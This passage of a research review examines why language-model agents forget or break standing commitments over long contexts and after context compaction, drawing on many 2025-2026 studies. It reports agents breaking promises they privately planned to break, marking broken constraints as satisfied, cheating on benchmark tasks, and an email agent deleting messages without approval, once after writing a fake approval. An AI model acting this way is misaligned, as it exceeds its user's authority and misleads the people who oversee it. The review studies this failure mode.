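The required advantage grows only logarithmically, by 2.3 points for each tenfold increase in length. But if the scores have a ceiling, *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that all softmax weights shrink in proportion to 1/*n*. *LaPA²* (2025) applies the same reasoning to a block of text at the start of the input. If the block's tokens score no higher on average than the rest, its share of attention equals its share of the length. A 500-token system prompt would then get 5% of the attention in a 10,000-token context and 0.3% in a 150,000-token one. A model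 that has learned to give its instructions high scores will give them a larger share.

Real competitors' scores also vary. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) shows that the necessary correction depends on how many competitors score close to the top one. It can range from the square root of the logarithm of the length to the square of that logarithm.

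Engineers can build a correction into the model. In *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, Nakanishi (2025) multiplies every score by *c* ln *n*, where *c* is a constant. The *e*^*d* in the formula then becomes *n*^(*cd*), and as long as *cd* is greater than 1, the relevant token no longer loses weight as the input grows. Models with this change found key information in long contexts more reliably. *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that a uniform correction is too crude because heads need different amounts of it. Dilution therefore depends on the model's design and can differ between models that accept equally long inputs.

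### Position, order and practice

Another explanation concerns how a model represents distance. Many open models use rotary position embedding, or RoPE. A head compares a list of numbers for the current token with a list for an earlier one. RoPE groups these numbers into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The resulting score depends on the distance *m* between the tokens:

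*S*(*m*) = Σ *a*ₖ cos(*m*ωₖ + φₖ)

Here *a*ₖ and φₖ come from the content of the two tokens, and ωₖ is the rotation speed of pair *k*. With Llama 3's settings, the fastest pair completes more than 5,000 turns over 32,768 tokens, while the slowest completes about a hundredth of a turn. Fast pairs help a head distinguish neighboring positions, but their contribution fluctuates almost like noise over long distances. The contribution of slow pairs is stable over long distances but barely changes from one position to the next.

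Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, describe two resulting failures. In a semantic reversal, a relevant token scores higher than an irrelevant one at a short distance but lower at a longer distance, even with the same two tokens. In positional insensitivity, a head cannot distinguish two adjacent positions. Suppressing the fast pairs reduces semantic reversal but worsens positional insensitivity. Du, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably*, prove that the chance of a reversal approaches one half as the context grows.

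Leading models can find single needles in a million tokens, so the proof is not a reason to expect complete failure at long range. Across 49 task settings, Wu and colleagues found that reasoning tasks suffered mainly from reversals and retrieval tasks mainly from insensitivity. When they changed the strength or rotation of the fast pairs, accuracy improved in almost two thirds of the settings, by up to 20 points for Qwen3-8B and 25 for Llama-3.1-8B. These results are the best of several versions tried on the same examples, so a user should expect smaller gains.

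Exact copying may survive because it relies on a small set of heads. In *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) disabled 87 such heads in OLMo-2-7B, and the model's score on a needle test fell from 100% to zero. Disabling 87 random heads had no effect. Within the copying heads, recall depended mostly on the slow pairs, which remain stable over distance. These heads plausibly keep working at distances that already disturb the heads needed for calculation, but this is still a guess.

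The order of processing creates a further bias. Because of the causal mask, the rule that each token can draw only on itself and earlier ones, early tokens can influence the output through many more routes than late ones. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) calculates the effect for a simplified network with *H* layers, in which each layer just averages over the tokens so far. The influence of a token at a fraction *x* of the way through the input is

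(ln(1/*x*))^(*H*−1) / (*H* − 1)!

With one layer, every position has an influence of 1. With two layers, influence is 4.6 at the 1% mark, 0.7 in the middle and 0.01 at the 99% mark. Real networks also carry each token's own information forward from layer to layer, which favors recent tokens. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) shows that these effects together often produce a U-shaped curve like the one Liu and colleagues measured.

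The last possible cause is what Mohsin and colleagues call positional under-training. Most training texts are short, so during training a model rarely has to connect tokens that are tens of thousands of positions apart.

### What masked filler rules out

With the filler masked, the number of competing tokens is the same as in the short problem, so attention spread over the filler cannot explain the loss. The causal mask cannot explain it either, because the same tokens attend to one another in the same order. Only the distance between evidence and question has changed, and Llama still lost 50 points on sums and 21 on multiple choice. This result is consistent with an effect of RoPE, whose attention scores depend directly on distance, and with too little training at such distances. Some of the loss may also come from the strangeness of the input, since ordinary text never contains a gap of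 30,000 empty positions.

When the spaces come before the evidence, the evidence is close to the question, but the model can attend to the spaces. The losses of 7 to 20 points in that variant could come from dilution or from unfamiliarity with long blank stretches, but not from a long gap between evidence and question. A single cause is therefore unlikely to explain all the losses in these two small models.

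Training can partly reverse the decline. Rodionov and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B on examples with up to 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text and tested it with 32,000. Its reasoning returned to almost the length it had without filler, but its accuracy recovered less fully. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.8%, while the retrained model reached 96.1% on the problems alone.

The right remedy for an agent depends on the cause. Repeating a promise just before each move shortens the distance to it, but the rest of the context still competes for attention. Reciting the relevant facts into a fresh prompt addresses both the distance and the competing context.

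### Long tasks that remain hard

By 2026, leading models could use long inputs well on some demanding tasks but failed almost completely on others of the same length. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, Jain and Velingker (2026) gave models a list of about 26,000 random words, or 128,000 tokens. The basic task was to find the only five consecutive words in alphabetical order. Some versions of the list also contained eight near misses, which were alphabetical runs of five with two words swapped. The scores below are for the models' high reasoning settings.

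| | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Find the five-word run** | 97% | 62% | 43% |
| **With near misses scattered through the list** | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| **With near misses close to the run** | 98% | 70% | 64% |
| **Find the longest run, with no length given** | 23% | 12% | 2% |

The length is the same in every row, so the differences come from content. When the near misses were close to the right answer, they did no harm and may have helped by marking the area to search. When they were scattered through the list, the model had to check many places carefully. Scattered near misses did much less harm on real documents, where Opus 4.6 fell only from 61% to 49%.

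Some of the low scores reflect a 16,000-token limit on output, and most failures came from reaching it. Raising the limit to 128,000 tokens increased GPT-5.4's score on the basic task from 62% to 92%. But when the input used shorter words, so that 60,000 of them fit into the same number of tokens, the score fell from 92% to 10% even with the higher limit, so the number of places a model has to check can matter more than the number of input tokens.

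Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LONGHARNESS BENCH*, tested newer models on tasks closer to an agent's work. They compared reading the whole input directly with using several harnesses, which are programs that let a model search the text, run code or call itself on smaller pieces. In one task, GPT-5.6-sol had to follow an eight-step calculation through 320 shuffled records, where each result determined what to look for next. By direct reading, it got everything right in 94% of cases, so several steps of reasoning over about 120,000 tokens were not a major obstacle in themselves.

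The same model did worse when it had to compare every item with every other. In one task, 15 of 700 memos contained a claim that contradicted facts in other memos. When it read the memos directly, the model identified exactly those 15 in 44% of cases, at $1.17 per case. With a harness called mini-swe-agent, it collected the facts in a table, wrote a script to check them, and succeeded every time at half the cost. With another harness, OpenCode, the model often reread the memos and succeeded in only 10% of cases, at $3.11 per case.

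No harness was best in every case. Mini-swe-agent had the highest average over the four tasks, 68% compared with 60% for direct reading, but on a search for people who met several conditions, it lowered the score from 58% to 42%. Weaker models usually gained more from a harness. For example, Qwen3.8-27B scored zero by direct reading and 38.5% with OpenCode.

The approach that worked on the memos suits a game log well because the log's entries have a fixed form. An agent that can run code could count its partner's defections with a short script and get the right number as easily in round 500 as in round 10, as long as the program keeps the log in a file the agent can open.

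## Commitments a model can state but no longer keeps

An agent can fail to keep a commitment that is still in its context. It may have forgotten the commitment, so that it cannot restate it on request. Or it may restate the commitment correctly but act against it, which is called the recall-compliance gap. For example, an agent that has promised to play grim trigger might explain the strategy perfectly in round 400 and then cooperate in round 401, even though the other player defected earlier.

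Stating a commitment but failing to keep it is similar to the failures in Du and Tian's experiments, where models copied out the evidence and still got the answer wrong. In those experiments, though, the question made clear which facts the model needed. A model has to follow a standing commitment even when the message it is responding to doesn't mention it.

Asking an agent about its promise reminds it of the promise, so experimenters use a forked probe. They copy the run and ask the copy the question. The original run continues without the question or answer in its context.

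### Models that recite a rule and break it

*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) used forked probes on seven models. In each conversation, the user set one standing rule, then asked follow-up questions on the same subject that never repeated the rule and often made it awkward to follow. For example, the user might demand exactly three bullet points in every answer, then ask for the pros and cons of several approaches. The five types of rule were numerical limits, answer formats, personas, facts to remember and conditional rules. Zhu and Yuan ran 125 tests on each model, spread over turns 3, 5, 7, 10 and 12.

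Zhu and Yuan counted an answer as a pass only if it satisfied both the current request and the standing rule. They call the share of answers that passed "retention". After each failure, they asked the model, in a copy of the conversation, to list the instructions in force.

| | Retention, all turns | Turn 3 | Turn 12 | Failures | Rule still recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-v4-Flash** | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | – |
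| **GPT-5.4-mini** | 98.4% | 96% | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| **DeepSeek-v4-Pro** | 96.0% | 92% | 96% | 5 | 4 |
| **Qwen3.6-Plus** | 95.2% | 92% | 96% | 6 | 5 |
| **GPT-5.4** | 94.4% | 100% | 96% | 7 | 6 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 90.4% | 92% | 88% | 12 | 10 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 62.4% | 64% | 54% | 47 | 43 |

In 70 of the 79 failures (88.6%), the model could still state the rule. Excluding Gemini, which accounts for most of the failures, the share is 84.4%. In one follow-up case, the user wanted every response to end with its word count in brackets. GPT-5.4-mini gave a sensible answer about the weather but left out the count, though it restated the rule correctly in a copy of the same conversation.

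The strict scoring probably makes the gap look larger than it is. In a smaller follow-up, Zhu and Yuan scored the request and the rule separately for 70 outputs. Thirty failed the strict test, but 17 of those kept the rule and fell short only on the request. If the main test was similar, some of its 70 cases were incomplete answers rather than broken commitments.

A model may fail the recall probe because it refuses to reveal its instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 once refused to state a rule it was following. Gemini recalled the rule in 43 of 47 failures in the main test but passed none of its ten recall probes in the follow-up, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The other models could recall the rule in 17 of 20 failures, so the finding doesn't depend on Claude or Gemini. The paper gives two figures for average retention of personas, 89.7% in the text and 95.2% in the table, but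 both the text and the table place conditional rules lowest and remembered facts highest.

Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, found the same gap in a different task. Seven models wrote research proposals from briefs with five to eight hard constraints. Over six turns, the user kept asking for improvements, such as more novelty or an extra component. Forked probes after the first five turns showed that the models could restate the constraints almost perfectly. As judged by Claude Opus 4.6, the share of runs that ended with a stretched or broken constraint ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B.

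Those figures depend heavily on the judge. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%. Most of the cases Opus flagged were mild, such as a proposal that strained a limit. Human raters found outright violations in 36.6% of the pressured proposals they read and in 7.7% of those written in a single turn, which is good evidence that the pressure has a real effect.

Kruthof had the models end each proposal with a checklist of the constraints. When the checklist included a constraint that the proposal had stretched or broken, the model marked it as satisfied in 223 of 229 cases and never flagged a problem. Asking an agent whether it has kept a commitment may therefore reveal no more than asking it to restate the commitment.

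### Does the gap widen with depth?

Zhu and Yuan's main test gives much clearer evidence of a gap between stating and keeping a commitment than of a decline over turns. Average retention at the five depths, from turn 3 to turn 12, was 90.9%, 91.9%, 90.7%, 91.4% and 90.0%. Gemini accounts for all of the small drop between turns 3 and 12. The other six models together failed seven of 150 tests at turn 3 and six of 150 at turn 12. Even the size of Gemini's decline is uncertain, because its reported score of 54% at turn 12 is impossible with 25 pass-or-fail tests.

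These conversations were also short. By turn 12, a model was processing only about 2,000 tokens per response, far fewer than in the terse log of a 500-round game. In Kruthof's study, the longest context filled 6.3% of the model's window. Neither experiment tests commitments in long contexts, but both show that a model can stop keeping a commitment it can still state even when the context is short.

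Zhu and Yuan did find a decline when they extended some conversations to 50 turns. On 40 conversations, retention fell between turns 20 and 50 from 92.5% to 82.5% for GPT-5.4, from 47.5% to 32.5% for Gemini, and from 100% to 95% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash. A second extension, without Gemini, used 12 conversations with exact rules. Across six models, compliance was 94.4% at turn 12, 95.8% at turn 30 and 90.3% at turn 50, or three more failures in 72 tests at turn 50 than at turn 12. GPT-5.4's compliance was the same at turns 12 and 50.

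At turn 50, the models recalled the numerical rules every time but broke them in 5 of 24 tests. In all five, the model had to count something in its own answer. Counting words while writing them is hard at any point in a conversation, so the models may have broken these rules because they miscounted.

*StateWise* (2026) reports a steeper decline. A model without the paper's special training followed its standing rules 88.7% of the time on the first turn and 65.3% on the eighth, with a small drop at every turn. However, users in these conversations change and withdraw rules, so the rules may simply have been harder to keep track of in later turns.

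Researchers had already seen instructions fade during conversations with older models. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other under different system prompts, such as "Always reply in French." At each round, they made a copy of the conversation and replaced the partner's message with a test question. Within eight rounds, the model followed its own instruction noticeably less and had begun to follow its partner's.

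To look for the cause, Li and colleagues measured how much attention a smaller LLaMA2 model gave its system prompt. This attention fell sharply from one turn to the next but stayed nearly level while the model was writing. If attention spread evenly over a growing context, the prompt's share would fall with every token, whoever wrote it, so the partner's text seems to have had an effect beyond its length. These models are long obsolete, but the tendency to adopt a partner's instructions would matter a good deal in a repeated game, where the partner's messages fill much of the transcript.

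A model can also break a promise almost as soon as it makes one, so a broken promise in round 400 is evidence of decline only if the same agent would have kept it in round 10. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) asked models to open a set of files one at a time. In all ten sessions, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed and then took a shortcut. None of the six models tested, most of them from 2024 and 2025, followed the instruction under default conditions. When Shin removed the tools that made the shortcut possible, compliance rose to 75%. The models did not ignore procedures in general, since they kept a required audit trail 97% of the time.

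### Prohibitions and requirements

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) gives the clearest example of compliance declining as a session gets longer. Twelve models worked through a scripted session to debug a web application. In turn 2, each read a policy file with eight rules about format and wording. Three were requirements, such as including an incident number in every response, and five were prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. At turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, the user asked for a detailed summary of the incident, and a program checked the response against all eight rules.

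Gamage recorded results for individual rules in four models. In Mistral Large 3, compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, but every response at those turns contained the incident number. The table shows compliance at turns 5 and 25, with 30 trials per figure.

| | Mistral Large 3 | Nemotron 120B | Qwen 3.5 | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
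| **Include the incident number** | 100 → 100% | 37 → 100% | 100 → 100% | 100 → 100% |
| **Begin with "STATUS:"** | 100 → 100% | 57 → 100% | 100 → 100% | 100 → 100% |
| **End with an audit mark** | 100 → 100% | 43 → 87% | 47 → 33% | 100 → 100% |
| **No bullet points** | 73 → 20% | 77 → 63% | 60 → 10% | 100 → 100% |
| **No code blocks** | 100 → 53% | 100 → 100% | 100 → 93% | 100 → 100% |
| **No headers** | 100 → 87% | 100 → 100% | 100 → 100% | 100 → 100% |
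| **No first person** | 100 → 97% | 100 → 97% | 100 → 93% | 100 → 100% |
| **No "however"** | 100 → 100% | 100 → 97% | 100 → 100% | 100 → 100% |

Gamage's conclusion that prohibitions decay while requirements hold is broader than the table supports. The ban on bullet points decays steadily in Mistral and Qwen, and the ban on code blocks decays less evenly, and only in Mistral. The other prohibitions mostly hold, while Qwen often omits the required audit mark at every depth. Gemma had only two violations in 363 trials, for unknown reasons.

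The strength of a model's habits may matter as much as whether a rule forbids or requires something. Models are strongly inclined to use bullet points in a detailed incident summary, but they can easily write one without the word "however". Gamage tried to account for this by rating each rule's difficulty, and classed both the requirement to repeat the incident number and the ban on bullet points as hard. But repeating a number does not require a model to suppress a habit.

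Kruthof's results also suggest that prohibitions are not weak in general. Models kept them better than any other type of constraint, with 2.5% unmet, compared with 19.8% for limits on resources. However, his conversations were much shorter than Gamage's, and his prohibitions concerned the substance of a research plan. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) found that compliance also varied by instruction in real software projects, where coding agents followed some standing instructions consistently and others never.

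Gamage did not ask the models to restate the rules, so the experiment shows decay in compliance without showing whether recall stayed intact.

### Length, content and self-renewing phrases

Gamage's explanation is attention dilution, the spreading of attention over more and more tokens. To test it, Gamage ran each session in two versions, one as described above and one with descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools added, about 10,000 tokens in all. A third version, the padding control, replaced these with 20 descriptions of the same structure that dealt only with neutral monitoring data. If length alone causes the damage, the padding should do as much harm as the cloud tools.

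The cloud tools raised the share of sessions with a broken rule by about 13 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7 in Llama 3.3 70B. Replacing the tools' text with longer padding reproduced 38% of the increase in Gemini and none of it in Llama, so most of the harm in both models came from the content of that text rather than its length.

Only those two models had the padding control. The claim about prohibitions is based on Mistral, Qwen and Nemotron, which were tested without it. Mistral's results still give some reason to doubt that length was the main cause, because it obeyed the ban on bullet points about 40% of the time, averaged over the six depths, with or without the extra 10,000 tokens. Qwen's compliance at turn 5, by contrast, fell from 60% to 10% when Gamage added the cloud tools, and without a padding control it is impossible to tell whether the tools' length or their content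 caused the drop.

Another possibility is that required phrases persist because each use adds a copy to the transcript. Once several responses include the incident number, the model can continue the pattern without referring back to the policy file. Leaving out bullet points adds no such phrase to copy, and a single lapse adds an example of the forbidden format, which can lead to more lapses.

Gamage doubts that self-renewal is the whole explanation, because requirements should then hold from the start, and in Nemotron they did not. But a pattern that the model picks up from its own responses would take time to form. Nemotron's compliance with the incident-number rule rose from 37% at turn 5 to 100% at turn 25, as self-renewal would predict. The idea could be tested by rewriting the earlier responses so that they all obey the rules, then checking whether the model still complies late in the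 session. Gamage leaves this experiment to future work.

### From formatting rules to promises

An agent might promise its partner never to defect first (a prohibition) and to report every round (a requirement). If Gamage's pattern carries over to these promises, the agent might defect without provocation late in a run while still reporting on time. A partner who judged its reliability by these reports would miss the problem. This is an inference from rules about formatting, and Gamage notes that decay in more meaningful rules is untested.

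The comparison is also imperfect because an agent that doesn't defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma must cooperate, and the log records each cooperation. A long run of mutual cooperation could therefore help the agent keep a promise never to defect first, just as earlier responses help it keep including the incident number. The agent might be most likely to break the promise just after a mistake, when the log already contains a defection to imitate.

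*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence on whether agents keep promises in repeated games. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others and then made its actual move. When all five agents ran on the same model, broken announcements became more common over time in only one of the 18 combinations of model and game. In the others, the rate stayed level or fell. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, Claude Opus 4.6 broke all its announcements in the first round, 6% in the second and between 12% and 28% after that.

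Many of these agents already planned to break their announcements when they made them. In the combinations with the most broken announcements, more than 90% of the breaches appeared in the agent's private plan. The exception was GPT-5.2 in a game where one player has to take a loss for the group. Its rate of broken announcements rose from 10% to more than 33% within five rounds, and few of these breaches appeared in its plans. Shi and colleagues suggest that the model learned to let others volunteer. Since agents made new announcements every round, the experiment cannot show whether they would keep a promise made hundreds of rounds earlier.

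A companion study, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), reports that leading models readily break public promises even in one-shot games, where there is no history to lose track of. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines promises that agents could never have kept because their tools do not allow it. Before attributing a broken promise to a long context, an experimenter has to check that the agent could have kept the promise and intended to.

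### What reminders reveal about the cause

Reminders often restored compliance in Zhu and Yuan's experiment, but not always, which suggests that agents don't break commitments only because they have lost track of them. After a message that repeated the rule and asked the model to resume following it, GPT-5.4-mini recovered fully in both of its failed conversations and Gemini in 25 of 47. Placing the rule before every turn recovered 62% of the lost compliance on average. To recover the rest, the researchers had to convert the rule into a check that a program could run, and have the model try again when its answer failed.

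Kruthof reminded the models to return to the brief after turns 2 and 4, with uneven results. The share of runs with a stretched or broken constraint fell from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3-235B but hardly changed for Llama-3.3-70B, at 93.4% without the reminders and 92.1% with them. Llama, at least, had not lost access to the constraints.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember When It Matters*, tested reminders on agents with longer tasks. Their system, developed at Meta, adds a second model that watches the agent's recent steps, takes notes and decides at each step whether to insert a short reminder. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 39 of 85 command-line tasks instead of 32. When Opus 4.6 was also the agent, the number rose only from 37 to 39. In one customer-service case, a customer claimed Gold status, but the airline's records showed an ordinary membership.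 The agent paid compensation based on this claim when it worked alone, but not when it was reminded to rely on verified records.

The researchers describe the underlying problem as information that no longer influences the agent's next decision, even when it is still in the context. They tested several versions of the system on 278 customer-service conversations, with Sonnet 4.5 as the agent, to find out which part helped.

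| Help for the agent | Conversations solved |
|---|---|
| **None** | 153 |
| **Notes, with reminders only when the second model judges them useful** | 170 |
| **Notes, with a reminder at every step** | 171 |
| **Reminders from a second model that keeps no notes** | 169 |
| **All notes visible to the agent, no reminders** | 163 |

The timing of the reminders made no difference to this total, although well-timed ones gave more even results across the airline, retail and telecom conversations. A second model without notes helped almost as much as one with them. It saw only the task description and recent messages, so it could not have retrieved much from early in the run. Some of the benefit may come from having a stronger model monitor the agent. The results are consistent with commitments staying in the context but no longer affecting the agent's behavior, though they do not establish this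 as the cause.

Reminders can also do harm when a commitment no longer applies. Zhu and Yuan had users change or withdraw a rule partway through a conversation. Without reminders, the models wrongly followed the old rule in 1 of 35 cases. When a program kept inserting the old rule, they followed it in 26 of 35, and when the program inserted the updated rule, they followed the old one in none. If a partner releases an agent from a promise in round 200, a program that repeats the original promise every round may lead the agent to keep it for the rest of the game.

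## Commitments lost when history is cut or summarized

In the commitment experiments described so far, the commitment was still in the context when the agent broke it. An agent can also break a commitment because the program that runs it has removed the commitment from the context. Better use of long inputs doesn't help then, since the model no longer receives that text. A forked probe usually distinguishes the two cases, because an agent can't restate a commitment that is gone from its context.

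### Sliding windows and compaction

A sliding window keeps only the most recent part of the history. If a program keeps the last 100 rounds of a game, the agent's context when it chooses its move in round 106 contains rounds 6 to 105, and a promise from round 5 has just dropped out. An experimenter can calculate in advance when a given promise will drop out.

AWS's *Compaction* describes how automatic compaction works for Claude models. When the server detects that the input has passed a set number of tokens, the model writes a summary of the conversation and continues from it. On later requests, the server discards every message before the summary. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, developers can also keep the last few turns word for word and summarize only the older ones.

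Developers usually compact before the window is full. The default threshold is 90% of the window in both Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction* and the UK AI Security Institute's *Compaction*, a guide to its testing software. The model has to read the history to summarize it, so the history must still fit. Smaller requests are also cheaper. Another reason, according to Anthropic, is that responses get worse as a conversation grows, a decline that Chroma calls context rot.

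Many programs keep the full history in storage, but summarizing it afresh for every request would be slow and expensive. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) estimates that condensing 800,000 tokens to 100,000 with Claude Fable 5 costs $13 and takes about 26 minutes. These programs instead carry each summary forward, and the next compaction condenses it along with the newer messages. A promise missing from one summary will therefore be missing from the next, unless someone repeats it or the agent finds it in a file.

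### An inbox agent that stopped waiting for approval

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) modeled an experiment on a reported incident in which an email agent began deleting its user's messages after a compaction. Their agent, which ran on the open model gpt-oss-120b, had to go through 460 emails and suggest which to delete, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the program compacted it. A scripted user then told the agent to continue but never approved a deletion.

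The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterward, it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction. When the researchers resumed from the same summaries but repeated the instruction in the first message, the agent deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions.

The instruction survived in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions without it (37%) and in 2 of the 25 with it (8%). The sessions were not all independent, because the researchers made only 20 summaries and continued each with five different phrases, such as "Keep going." No session went past 100,000 tokens without compaction, so some deletions might have happened late in the task even without compaction.

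The 13 sessions with a repeated instruction suggest that compaction did more than remove one sentence. In a session that the paper shows in detail, the summary also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails, and repeating the instruction does not correct that change. In one of the 13 sessions, the agent wrote a statement resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email.

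### Early rules are the easiest to lose

Wang and colleagues also measured how often compaction preserves standing instructions. They wrote 15 instructions, such as a ban on sending emails on the user's behalf, and inserted each into 150 contexts, 50 each from chat, tool use and web research. Most contexts were about 100,000 tokens long. On average, the compaction methods kept 17% of the instructions.

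This average combines very different results. Keeping only the last five turns preserved almost none of the instructions, because they came at the start. GPT-5.4-mini, tested on contexts of 220,000 tokens, kept between 6.7% and 98% of them, depending on the setting. The open models' summaries were usually only 350 to 850 tokens long for a context of 100,000.

An instruction's position made a large difference. The table shows how often it survived in tool-use conversations that gpt-oss-120b summarized.

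| Position of the instruction | 50,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 59% | 36% |
| **Middle** | 70% | 57% |
| **End** | 81% | 80% |

The summary request comes after the whole conversation, so it is always close to an instruction at the end, while a longer context puts it farther from an instruction at the start. The summaries hardly grew with the input, so a longer context also left less room for each detail, but that should have made late instructions more likely to be lost too. Length can thus cause deletion indirectly, because the model writing the summary may overlook an early promise in a long context.

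Calling an instruction important raised its survival rate from 24% to 38% with the same model and summary prompt. A separate list worked much better, preserving 90% to 95% of standing instructions, depending on the setting. A small model read each user message, noted any standing instructions and added them after the summary. In a game, the list would also need to include the agent's own promises, which this version leaves out because it draws only on user messages.

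### Putting the rule back

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested more directly whether the missing text causes the violations. Each episode begins with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The agent then gets a series of harmless tasks, followed by a request it can fulfill only by breaking the rule. A program checks the agent's action, for example whether the recipient's address is outside the company. There were nine such scenarios, and each single-model percentage below comes from 27 episodes.

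| Share of episodes with a violation | Rule never given | Rule in context | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V4-Flash** | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| **Kimi-K2.5** | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| **GPT-5.4-mini** | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| **Qwen3.6-27B** | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash** | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| **GLM-5.1** | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| **All seven** | 47% | 0% | 30% |

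Three models judged whether the summary still contained the rule in 81 of the compacted episodes. By majority vote, 18 of the summaries did. The agent violated the rule in none of those 18 episodes and in 40% of the other 63.

The best evidence comes from a test on GLM-5.1, which had committed no violations when working from its own summaries. Chen gave it a summary without the rule, and it broke the rule in 60% of episodes. When he put the rule back into the same summary, violations fell to zero, so removing the rule was enough to cause them. The model also obeyed the rule every time in an uncompacted context of 5,900 tokens, but that is too short to show that length never matters.

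Chen also had three models continue from one another's summaries. Agents working from GLM's summaries broke the rule in 7% to 13% of episodes. With DeepSeek's summaries, the rate ranged from 33% for Claude to 93% for DeepSeek itself. That range suggests that the agent matters too, although Chen concludes that only the summarizer does. The summarizer largely determines whether the summary keeps the rule, and the agent's own tendencies matter more when the rule is missing.

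Those habits also help explain why compaction affected some rules more than others. It raised violations by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 for safety norms that models often follow without being told, such as not revealing personal data. A truce with a particular partner is more like the spending limit, although an agent that tends to cooperate might keep it anyway.

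The increase in violations also depended on where the rule appeared. There was no increase when the rule was in the system prompt, which the program did not compact. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule was in a user's message and by 33 points when it was in a tool's output. A promise that an agent makes in the middle of a game is also in the messages, so compaction can lose it unless the program copies it elsewhere.

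Keeping only recent text was the worst of four methods, with violations in 38% of episodes. A method that also kept the oldest turn had none, because the rule was in that turn. Repeated compaction raised the violation rate, which reached 78% after four rounds. Chen's remedy is to pin the rule by adding its exact words again after every compaction. This took about 47 tokens and eliminated violations in all seven models.

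### Why benchmark scores can stay the same

Compaction seems to do little harm in long coding tasks. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents reproduce research papers, rebuild programs and train small models, with compaction triggered at different points between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted its context about 15 times per run at the lowest setting, compared with 2 at the highest, but its scores hardly changed. Claude Opus 4.6's scores were also stable. With early compaction, the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on the research papers instead of about 0.60.

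The researchers attribute this to the tasks having a fixed goal and the agent saving its work in files, which it can open after a compaction to see what it has done. But the rules about how to work may exist only in the context. In the program-rebuilding task, the agent had to write original code, not copy the reference program, and not use the internet. The first summary omitted 0.92 of these three rules on average, and the tenth omitted 1.93, even though the summary prompt asked for constraints that should persist. Part of this increase may be because more of the later summaries came from GPT models, which compacted more often than Claude and also lost more rules.

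Losing the rules does not explain why agents started to cheat, since the cheating began before the first compaction. The researchers suggest that cheating may instead have led agents to drop the rules, because an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to repeat it in a summary.

Salle and colleagues then examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 constraints before a compaction. The next summary omitted 6.2% of the specifications of what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions on how to work and 36.8% of those on what to leave alone.

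Overall, 81% of the constraints survived, far more than the 17% in Wang and colleagues' tests. The two figures are hard to compare because more than a third of the constraints in the real sessions described the product itself, while Wang and colleagues inserted instructions into conversations that often had nothing to do with them. Losses in ordinary use are probably closer to those in the real sessions, at least for coding. Even there, about one in three instructions on how to work was lost, though the study didn't measure whether the agents then broke them.

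Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, found much greater harm to task performance. They selected 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. Partway through each task, they compacted the history to about a tenth of its length and let the agent continue. The agent finished an average of 56.7% of the tasks across the twelve models that wrote summaries, and 68.5% with summaries from Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve.

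The agent could take only as many further steps as an earlier successful run had needed, so it could fail just by repeating a few steps. The results still support Salle and colleagues' explanation, because the timing of compaction had opposite effects on two kinds of task.

| Tasks finished, by point of compaction | 25% of the run | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Web search** | 52.9% | 42.6% | 34.6% |
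| **Coding** | 64.0% | 72.7% | 86.1% |

Late in a coding task, much of the work is already saved in files. In a search task, the findings are only in the context, so the later compaction happens, the more of them it puts at risk. A game agent faces a similar risk unless its program saves the moves and messages to a file.

### Agents that repeat finished work

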